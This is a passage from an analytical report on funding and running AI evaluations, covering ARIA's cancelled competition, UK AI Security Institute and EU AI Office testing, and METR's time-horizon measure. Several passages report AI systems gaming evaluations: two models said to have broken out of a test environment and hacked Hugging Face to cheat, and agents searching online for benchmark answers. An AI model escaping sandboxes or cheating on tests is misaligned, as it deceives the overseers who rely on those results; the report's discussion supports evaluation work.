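The applications teams lost the chance to compete for the second phase, which would have paid two to four of them to build a full product. One team, led by the start-up HASH, had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes. ARIA let all the existing projects finish and considered extending a few. The teams no longer had the main AI system their test problems were designed to measure, though they may have found other uses for the problems.

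ARIA broke no existing contract, so the losses were mainly unpaid work and missed opportunities. Strong teams might still stop applying to a funder that often cancelled competitions at the last minute. Shorter applications reduce that risk, so the five-page limit in the 2026 call is an improvement in that respect.

### Whether the new direction is better

ARIA stopped a large competition in two conversations and announced a new use for the money within about two months of the cancelled deadline, but carrying out the change took longer. ARIA published the revised plan and opened the cybersecurity call in May 2026, nearly eight months after that deadline, and the first cybersecurity projects were not due to start until September.

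There is little evidence so far on whether the money is now better spent. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a page about the theory teams' work, lists 22 teams. ARIA expects them to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages for models, rules and proofs, which Ammann still described as a goal in May 2026. A later version of the programme's page, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, says that ARIA will name the cybersecurity winners "in the coming months" and review later applications every quarter, instead of about once a month as planned in the call. Someone who applies at a random time would then wait an average of six or seven weeks for the next review, instead of two.

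The public account of the change also comes almost entirely from ARIA. Dalrymple, Ammann and the agency's leaders made the decision, so it is unsurprising that they describe it as a success.

ARIA could test the forecast behind its decision fairly easily. It already has the problems that its applications teams wrote for the cancelled organisation, and it could give them to the best commercial models every few months and publish the results. If these systems can build a sound model of a supply chain and train a controller that provably follows the rules, Dalrymple was right to expect these abilities by default. If they are good at proofs but bad at the other tasks, ARIA cancelled work that it still needs. The objection about cost would also remain unanswered, because the machine-learning area was supposed to show that a controller with guarantees could outperform one without them.

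A similar doubt applies to the new direction. If AI companies soon have excellent proof-finding models, they and their customers might verify important software without ARIA's help. ARIA's best reply is that companies spend less on secure infrastructure than society needs, as they do on benchmarks, because everyone shares the benefits. ARIA also requires its teams to publish their specifications and proofs, which private firms would have less reason to do.

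### The same decision under a standard grant

An agency that awards standard grants could also have decided that no proposal deserved £18 million, but it would probably have taken longer to use the money for something else. On NSF's usual timetable, a new call for proposals would take about ten months to produce awards. In 2020, UKRI waited about two months for government permission to move money within its budget to COVID-19 research. ARIA's chief executive approved the cancellation in one call, though the sum was much smaller than UKRI's and stayed within the same programme.

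A standard grant would compare less well if the agency had already made the award. The research team could have asked to change its aims, but the agency would have had little power to impose a new direction, and few teams would propose cancelling their own project. ARIA hasn't faced this problem, because it cancelled an award that nobody had won and let its running projects finish. The case is better evidence that a funder can hold money back until late in a programme than that it can redirect researchers who have already started.

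A standard grant might also have started much sooner. NSF's first AI safety projects began about seven months after the call. On that schedule, a call in February 2024 would have had a machine-learning team at work by September, and Dalrymple would have had a year of results before deciding. ARIA's slow start made the project easier to cancel, but it also helped AI companies overtake it.

The freedom that let ARIA decide quickly also leaves outsiders with fewer ways to challenge the agency. ARIA's official tender notice for the applications area, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists no body to review complaints and refers readers to the ARIA Act 2022. ARIA could partly make up for this by publishing the evidence for a cancellation, along with a forecast that others can check later.

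## Governments that test AI themselves: the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office

ARIA changed its plans quickly but still had to find outside teams before any new research could start. A government that employs its own evaluators can start testing a new model the day it arrives. Britain has had its own evaluators since November 2023, when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act on developers of general-purpose models, has a smaller testing staff and contracts out much of the work.

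### Staff, early access and grants

The UK AI Security Institute is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In *The Alignment Project*, a page about its largest grant scheme, the institute reports having more than 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and priority access to leading models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

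The institute's grants are its only activity that has to wait for a funding cycle. Its staff evaluators could start on the electricity grid benchmark without the 13-month wait if some of them understood grid faults. Few AI specialists do, which is a good reason for the institute to fund outside researchers as well.

Early access also saves time because testing can start before the public has the model. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the British institute and its American counterpart published their joint evaluation four weeks later, on 19 November. Their evaluation of OpenAI's o1 came out on 18 December, 13 days after the model. Evaluators need to have tests ready to report this quickly, since writing new tasks for each model would take months.

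On its website, the AI Security Institute compares the hacking skills of closed models, which only their developers can run, with those of models that anyone can download. Two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A government that tests a closed model before release therefore has perhaps half a year to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar skills. A group that had to wait for a standard grant would start testing too late to give the same warning time.

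Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the institute's evaluation software. The software should shorten the time needed to build evaluations, even for researchers who depend on grants.

### Grants that began as "fast"

The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its first grant scheme at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. The scheme was to fund research on protecting hospitals, financial markets and other parts of society from AI failures. The institute's original notice, *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, said the call would open "shortly". The call, no longer described as "fast" in its name, opened on 15 October, according to techUK's *UK Launches £200,000 Grants for Systemic AI Safety* (2024).

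The timetable was still fairly quick. Applicants had until 26 November, and Think Digital Partners' *Government announces research programme to drive AI safety* (2024) lists the end of January 2025 for naming winners and February for the first grants. The first grants would then come four months after the call and nine months after the announcement in Seoul. The first phase had £4 million of an £8.5 million fund, for about 20 projects of up to £200,000 each.

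The institute did not shorten the review much. Two parts of UKRI ran the competition, and more than 150 outside reviewers reduced over 300 applications to 82. An expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes the process but is undated, so it is unclear whether the grants went out in February.

Little of this money went to AI evaluation. Only two of the 20 project titles mention it, one for an Oxford project on AI agents that operate computers and the other for a King's College London project on how groups of agents cooperate. If both projects received the maximum, they received £400,000 in total, a tenth of the first phase. Some other projects probably include testing, such as one on how well AI systems can work out where a photograph was taken.

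### The 12-week promise

The institute's £5 million Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 with grants of up to £200,000. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, officials promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. Twelve weeks from the opening was 28 May, but the fund accepted applications until 1 August. UKAuthority, a trade publication, understood the promise as a decision within 12 weeks of each submission.

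The timetable on the AI Security Institute's own grants page was much longer than either reading. It allowed up to 12 weeks to choose a shortlist from short expressions of interest, four to six weeks for applicants to write a full application with help from one of the institute's researchers, and up to 12 more weeks for a decision. The total could reach 30 weeks, two and a half times as long as promised. Work would then start within four weeks of both sides signing the agreement.

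The fund may have taken longer still. A notice on the government's procurement site, Contracts Finder (2025), gives 1 April 2026 as the start date, almost 13 months after the fund opened. The end date is the same, so the date may be a placeholder. Officials last edited the notice in late October 2025, 12 weeks after applications closed, and it lists no winners.

The payment terms could have put off small groups more than the wait did. The institute planned to pay at the end of each project, after approving a final report, and would consider earlier part-payments case by case. A university can cover a year of salaries in the meantime, but a new non-profit with four engineers often can't. The NIH studies found that groups relying on a single grant are the ones that lose people when money comes late.

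### Eight hundred applications and sixty awards

The Alignment Project, the institute's largest scheme, funds research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. It combines public money with contributions from charities and companies, and opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on similar work the year before.

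The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out a tight schedule. Applicants had until 10 September to submit an expression of interest, with no more than 1,200 words on the problem, the plan and the budget. The institute aimed to shortlist applicants within a week, give those shortlisted four weeks to write a full application, and decide between 5 and 19 November. Successful teams could then have started by mid-December, less than five months after the call opened.

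*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The short first stage saved applicants a lot of work. If an expression of interest takes one day and a full application takes ten, applicants spent about 1,800 days in total, or 30 per award. They would have spent 133 days per award if all 800 had written full applications.

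The awards came out about three months behind schedule. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates them to 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the call opened. The announcement came as an international AI summit in India ended, so ministers may have delayed it to coincide with the summit, and the institute may have told applicants earlier.

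The official figures also changed between announcements. In February, the government described £27 million as "available", with a second round due that summer. The institute later reported awarding more than £27 million to over 60 projects in the first round, and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. Both accounts could be true if the institute spent the whole budget on the first round, an average of about £450,000 per project. Researchers who had waited for the summer round had to seek funding elsewhere.

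| Scheme | Planned wait from call to start | Wait shown in public records |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | About 4 months | Not dated |
| Challenge Fund | About 8 months, plus time to sign | Up to 13 months |
| Alignment Project | Under 5 months | Nearly 7 months to the announcement |

NSF's first AI safety projects started about seven months after the call for proposals, so the institute's grants were no faster than a well-run standard competition. The institute's grants also paid for little evaluation. The Alignment Project's guidance limits it to ways of preventing or controlling dangerous behaviour, and its three published examples are a safer design for AI systems, an economic theory of incentives for them, and a more predictable training method. One of the Challenge Fund's four priority areas covers evaluating "control protocols", the safeguards that restrain an untrustworthy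 AI system. The institute seems to do most of its evaluation itself and use grants for research that its staff have less time or expertise to do.

### Europe's eight-month limit and its testing tender

The EU pays for most of its research through Horizon Europe. Under the programme's 2021 regulation, the Commission has five months from the application deadline to tell applicants the result and eight months to sign the grant, a limit known as time to grant. Some awards are exempt, including European Research Council grants and proposals that need an ethics or security check.

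The limit prevents very long waits but does not make the process fast. It runs from the deadline to the signature, so it excludes the time when the call is open and the time spent hiring staff. With a three-month call and three months of hiring, the grid group could wait 14 months without the Commission breaking the rule. Under NSF's usual timetable, it would wait 13.

The AI Office instead put out a tender for technical help with assessing general-purpose models, funded by the Digital Europe Programme, which is separate from Horizon Europe. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the total as €9,080,000, divided into six lots.

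| Lot | Budget |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks | €1.8 million |
| Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million |
| Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million |
| Risks to society, such as discrimination | €1.2 million |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million |

*EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (Werner, 2025) reported on 17 July 2025 that the call was open, with a deadline of 25 August. At least one contract was under way about six months later, in January 2026, when Technopolis Group, the consultancy that had reviewed UKRI's pandemic funding, held its first meeting with the AI Office on risks to society. Technopolis will work on those risks until the end of 2028. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) announced on 2 February that the non-profit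 had won the CBRN lot with two partners and three subcontractors.

The contracts last three years, which is long for a subject that changes this fast, but the Commission included some flexibility. Its tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, requires contractors for the five risk lots to bring existing public tests into the Office's system, build new ones, and brief officials regularly on new models and methods. The Office can also order complex evaluations on demand, so when a new model comes out, it can ask a contractor to test it without opening another competition.

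Tests adapted from existing ones should be ready first. SecureBio (2026), one of FAR.AI's partners, will adapt its Virology Capabilities Test for the Office and then write new biological tests to fill gaps. However, the budget is tight. If the six organisations working on CBRN risks shared €1.8 million equally over three years, each would get €100,000 a year, roughly the cost of one specialist.

### Pay, pace and permanent staff

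In-house testing is fast because a government pays people to be available even when there is no new model to test. Suppose ten evaluators cost £120,000 each a year, including overheads. If they test six major models a year, each evaluation costs £200,000, the same as the institute's largest Systemic Safety grants. If they test only two, each costs £600,000. At the rate leading developers now release models, a permanent team is probably good value, but a small country that rarely gets early access might do better to buy tests when it needs them.

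Testing strong models also requires secure facilities. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. A university group with a £200,000 grant could hardly build an environment secure enough to hold such a model, but a government laboratory can spread the cost over many evaluations.

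Pay is a harder problem because the institute offers less than AI companies do, though Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that it has still attracted top technical people. The AI Office is further behind on staffing. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, according to Stan, and the European Commission (2026) was taking applications for contract staff until 8 September. Headcount alone can understate the office's ability, since its members helped run the cybersecurity tests in an international exercise a year earlier, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). But 36 people cannot test every important model in depth, so hiring contract staff is very important.

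In-house teams also depend on politics. In early 2025, Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name. The first grants had included studies of how automation affects workers' skills and how unions could train members about AI risks. After the change, the government announced the Challenge Fund with a "renewed security focus", and its press release put misuse and national security first. A multi-year grant would have given researchers on the older topics some protection, but a minister can redirect civil servants at once. Being close to government can also bring in money quickly. In October 2026, as public concern about AI rose, the government promised the institute another £120 million (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

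### Access by goodwill and access by law

The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so its early access depends on companies' cooperation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that this way of working has come under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grow louder. A company that dislikes an evaluation could offer less access next time, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful. That doesn't show that it has ever softened a report, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

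The institute can test downloadable models without anyone's permission, which gives it some independence. By its own figures, though, if it tested only these models, it would learn about new hacking skills four to seven months later than by testing closed models before release.

Companies also fund part of the institute's grants. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million for the Alignment Project, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon are partners too. The guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. This is less of a problem for alignment research than it would be for evaluation, where a company could favour tests that its models do well on. If the institute runs a large grant scheme for evaluation, it should keep AI developers out of choosing which applications to fund.

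The EU relies on law instead. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations, ask for corrective measures and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks later, on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

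Legal access does not determine what to test or what result would count as safe. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers still largely set those standards themselves, including when to stop testing, and need not disclose their choices. She proposes a public classification of these decisions, so that officials could compare companies without dictating what each should decide. The Office is also still working out how much access its testers should have inside companies. In late November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which independent evaluators get access to a developer's systems and staff similar to an employee's. The questions in the European Commission's *Call for participants* include when a developer may delay or redact what the evaluators publish.

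### What stays secret

The tender requires contractors to build new evaluation tools that are private to the Commission. Keeping the tasks secret helps keep them out of training data, so a regulator could reuse them on several generations of models, at least until the models master them.

Fewer people can find mistakes in a private test. OpenAI was able to audit SWE-bench Verified, and outside researchers found wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam, because the tasks and questions were public. A faulty private test could make a dangerous model look safe for years, or lead the European Commission to act against a company over a skill that its model doesn't have.

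The Commission could reduce that risk by having a second contractor confidentially check each test, and by publishing old tasks after replacing them. The British institute already publishes some of its research, including a study of AI persuasion in *Science*. It has more reason to withhold details of the vulnerabilities it finds, because attackers could exploit them before developers fix them.

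## Tests that can be renewed: METR's time horizons and refreshed benchmarks

Even a secret test needs replacing once models master it, and scores on the new test usually can't be compared with earlier ones. METR, the non-profit whose graph influenced ARIA's decision, avoids much of this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR can replace old tasks with harder ones and still report the result in hours.

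### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making trading-strategy testing software run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

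METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to make timed attempts at most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it successfully, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human timings.

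Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a curve for the chance *p* that the model succeeds on a task of length *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

The time horizon is *h*, the task length *t* at which *p* is one half, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon is two hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, then even, then 1 to 4, so they fall to a quarter each time the tasks get four times as long, which means β is 1. The same curve gives a horizon of half an hour at 80% reliability.

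A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish their tasks several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't even on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes when METR first measured it. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

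To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws random samples from its tasks and attempts, refits the curve each time and reports the range covering the middle 95% of results. For Claude Opus 4.5, the first estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. One of the measure's main creators, writing for METR (2026), had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The rate of growth is more certain, because an unusually hard batch of tasks lowers every model's horizon together.

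### From an hour to 27 hours

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The table shows how far newer models have come.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
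| Claude Opus 4.5 | Late 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 hours 18 minutes to 66 hours |

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of 207 days (almost seven months) since 2019.

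Part of that difference comes from the choice of tasks and years. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although many of the models were the same. The time horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 dropped by 57%, and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models. It could not rerun them all to check the old trend because some early models were no longer available and others would have needed heavily modified software.

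The growth rate is more stable when only the statistical analysis changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for errors in the human timings, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. One possible bias, still untested, could distort the doubling time itself. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, their times would make those tasks look shorter than they are.

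### Why METR had to replace its tasks

The January 2026 update more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. But on 5 March, Cotra (2026) described the benchmark as nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and it released its new tasks six months later.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. After Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she decided her forecast was much too low. The November figure was 27 hours, close to her forecast. The tasks had changed in between, so this does not fully vindicate the forecast, but one model's result near the top of a saturated test was a weak reason to abandon it.

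Timing people on long tasks is expensive. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. If it wanted three successful attempts at a 27-hour task, it would need about six attempts, or about 162 hours, because people in the original study succeeded in about half of their attempts at the longer tasks. At $150 an hour, a rate METR has used for skilled programmers, that is about $24,300 for one task and $729,000 for thirty such tasks. Some people would give up early, which would reduce the cost.

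The problem grows with each generation of models. METR tries to build tasks that models may be able to do in one or two years. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, those tasks should be ten to a hundred times longer than the ones models can do now. That means at least 270 hours, or about seven weeks for a person to make one attempt. METR's tasks are also self-contained, but people rarely work alone for that long, so it is unclear what a fair human comparison would be.

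Automatic scoring creates another difficulty, because developers can train a model on almost any task that a computer can score. METR expects scores on such tasks to overstate how well models do on other work, so its November update added tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two examples. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

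Models are also getting better at designing evaluations. METR's staff rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while those by models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Such ratings depend on who gives them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

### Funding time measured in doublings

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 2^(*m*/3.6) in *m* months. The table applies this formula to the funding delays from earlier sections, and also shows the results for a slower doubling time of 207 days.

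| Period | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 207 days per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-day decision | 1.07 times | 1.03 times |
| A 12-week decision, as the UK institute promised | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| A 6.49-month decision, NSF's average in 2025 | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| The 20 months from call to publication in the grid example | 47 times | 8 times |
| A 36-month grant | About 1,000 times | 39 times |

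The last row shows why this is only an illustration. Over three years, a plausible change in the doubling time changes the result by a factor of 26. A thousandfold rise from 27 hours would be a horizon of 27,000 hours, or about 13 years of full-time work. Nobody has timed a person on such a task, and METR's data cannot show whether the trend would continue that far.

Time horizons also vary by subject. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a computer screen, partly because models interpret images poorly. A funder therefore can't apply the table directly to tests of grid control or medical advice.

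Even in software, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes people does not add a fixed amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. They found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to five hours.

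In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that the trend greatly exaggerates what models can do at work. He compared horizons at 80% reliability with the companies' own data on real tasks. The horizons implied by the models' general benchmark scores were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and he found that the gap was growing.

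The comparison uses horizons estimated from a general index of benchmark scores, so errors in that conversion add to the gap. Some of the gap may also come from whose work is timed. When METR tested fixes to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. A company that timed its own employees would therefore get much shorter horizons than METR does for the same model. This could explain the gap's size but not its growth, so Naam's evidence is a good reason to expect slower progress on real work than on benchmarks.

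### Refreshed and hidden questions

A team can also keep a benchmark current by replacing its questions on a fixed schedule. LiveBench, which Colin White, Samuel Dooley and colleagues launched in 2024, draws on recent mathematics competitions, scientific papers, news articles and datasets. The team planned to add questions regularly and replace the whole set about every six months. At that rate, a three-year grant would have to pay for six versions.

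LiveCodeBench, by Naman Jain, King Han and colleagues, collects problems from programming contests and records when each appeared, so evaluators can limit a test to problems published after a model's training data ends. The dates also help detect contamination. One DeepSeek model did much worse on problems from after late summer 2023 than on older ones, which suggests it had seen some of the older ones in training.

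Fresh questions deal with contamination better than with saturation. A contest for human programmers is about as hard this year as last year, so a model that has learned to solve such problems will solve the new ones too. To avoid saturation, benchmark organisers have to make the questions harder as well as newer. Scores from different versions are then hard to compare unless someone reruns the older models, which METR found is not always possible.

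Keeping questions hidden is cheaper than replacing them. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, and in March METR (2026) checked whether the public ones inflated its results. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all of that drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on them, and Opus 4.6 is unusually good at this type of task, so METR thinks the result mostly shows how much a few tasks can change a horizon.

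Keeping test questions secret offers only limited protection. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that a published appendix describes most of METR's tasks in the range from a minute to 16 hours. A developer could pay for training data on similar tasks without seeing the real ones. Testing a model also means sending the questions to whoever runs it, so METR looks for providers that agree not to keep them.

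### Tests that generate new tasks

Software can write questions faster than experts can, as it did for OR-Bench, though some harmful prompts got past the models that checked them. METR's finding about evaluation design suggests that, for now, people should design the tests and models should produce many variations on them, because models have only just begun to design tests that experts would use.

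Some tests are renewed each time someone beats the record. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and each record becomes the starting point for the next. The Decoder reported that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models the March 2026 record and asked them to beat it, but they made only small contributions.

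This test has no maximum score that models can reach and no answer key to leak. But it measures one narrow skill, and progress may slow because the easy improvements have already been made. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain. If a model gains only half a percent, the model may be weak, or the problem may have little room left for improvement.

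### Shared software and running costs

Until January 2026, METR ran its tasks on Vivaria, software it had built itself. It then moved to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's free evaluation software.

Before switching, METR ran five models on the same tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. The overall results were similar, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. The time horizon estimate for o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect. Because the choice of software can affect the results, a team that switches halfway through a series should run some models on both systems.

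The best public figures on running costs come from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a 2025 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues. They ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or about $1.84 each. Their shared software cut the evaluation time from weeks to hours by running hundreds of virtual machines at once.

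If every model attempted every benchmark, that is about $490 per model per benchmark. A team that tested 20 new models a year on one benchmark would then spend roughly $10,000, which is little compared with one engineer's pay. Costs vary widely around that average, because a model that reasons at length on a hard task costs far more to run than one that answers quickly. In the speedrun test, METR capped spending at $10,000 for a single task. Running costs are therefore likely to rise as tasks get longer, even though the price of a given level of performance falls.

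People still have to check the results. Kapoor and colleagues used language models to read the logs and found some agents searching online for the benchmark instead of solving the task. METR also uses software to look for cheating, and then several people review the suspicious runs. A time-horizon evaluation involves about a thousand runs, which should take a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

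METR doesn't pay for all of its own computing. According to METR's website, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free usage. A university team without such arrangements would need grant money to cover these costs. Public funding would also make evaluators less dependent on the companies they test.

### Do methods age more slowly than questions?

The tasks METR added in January were almost used up within weeks, but METR was still using its March 2025 formula a year later. This suggests that test questions age quickly, while the knowledge needed to build and interpret tests ages slowly. That knowledge includes statistical methods, research on whether a test measures what it is meant to, techniques for building tasks, and records of how long tasks take people. A bug that took a programmer nine minutes to fix in 2025 is still a nine-minute task,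 and it still helps show how a weaker model compares.

METR's curve is a good test of this division because it went out of date. The original version used regularisation, a penalty on β², which made the curve slightly flatter than the data implied. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the trend hardly depended on this choice. But when METR removed the penalty in March 2026, its horizon estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%, while those for earlier models changed less.

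The reason is that few tasks were hard enough for the newest models to fail. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, and the test has almost no tasks longer than that. The formula gives a horizon of four hours with β at 1, and 5.7 hours with β at 0.8, which makes the curve slightly flatter. The model's results are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from an assumption about tasks it never attempted.

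The easiest tasks can also skew the estimates. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were better. Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. METR then tried other reasonable curves, and some lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

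Something similar happened in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, which measures how well the model does without first writing out its reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, compared with four for GPT-5.5, and the curve no longer fitted well. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. That may be a sensible stopgap, but it makes the result depend partly on assumed scores.

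Evaluation methods still seem to last longer than test questions, because METR could correct its time-horizon curve in one update and the growth rate barely depends on modeling choices. But a method can fail when it runs out of hard questions, so funding only better statistics would not keep an evaluation working.

Human timings are noisy, and METR estimates that about one in five is off by more than a factor of three. They also go out of date. More people now program with AI, so it may become difficult to find skilled programmers who are used to working without it. Whoever commissions new timings should record what help people had, or an hour of human work will no longer mean the same thing across measurements.

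*BRIDGE* (2026) aims to predict human times from models' performance, which would avoid a new study for each benchmark. This could save a lot of money, but it weakens the comparison because the human times would no longer be independent of the models they are meant to measure. Nguyen and Fithian's results also suggest that it would work badly for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes, where human time is only weakly related to how hard the tasks are for AI.

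### What each part needs from a funder

| Part of an evaluation | How fast it ages | Main cost | Funding that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and tasks | Months | Experts to write and check them | Small, frequent payments, with freedom to change the tasks |
| Statistics and research on validity | Years | Researchers' salaries | An ordinary multi-year grant |
| Human timings | Years, if well documented | Hours of skilled work | One large payment, with a duty to share the data |
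| Shared software | Years, with constant repairs | Permanent engineers | A stable budget, probably in a public institute |
| Running tests on new models | Each result dates within months | Computing and people to check the logs | A yearly budget that the team can spend without applying again |

Statistical work can wait for a standard grant if the data are public. Nguyen and Fithian's analysis was still useful 19 months after METR introduced the measure. ErnestScribbler used AI to write nearly all the code for the reanalysis, but had to ask METR for the data needed to test the remaining bias. If a funder required teams to release human timings with the participants' names removed, such checks would be possible at almost no extra cost.

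Grants are least suited to keeping test questions up to date, because that work has no natural end. Two evaluators writing new tasks and running them on new models would cost £240,000 a year, at the £120,000 each assumed earlier for a government team. Nearly all of that is pay, so a gap between grants would threaten the team more than a rise in computing prices would.

An agency could instead pay to build a test, then pay yearly to maintain it for as long as it still distinguishes between leading systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues' saturation index could help the agency decide when to stop, though a person should check why a value is high. When the payments end, the team could publish the old tasks and give the software and human timings to an institute that will keep them. Later teams could then time people only on the new, longer tasks.
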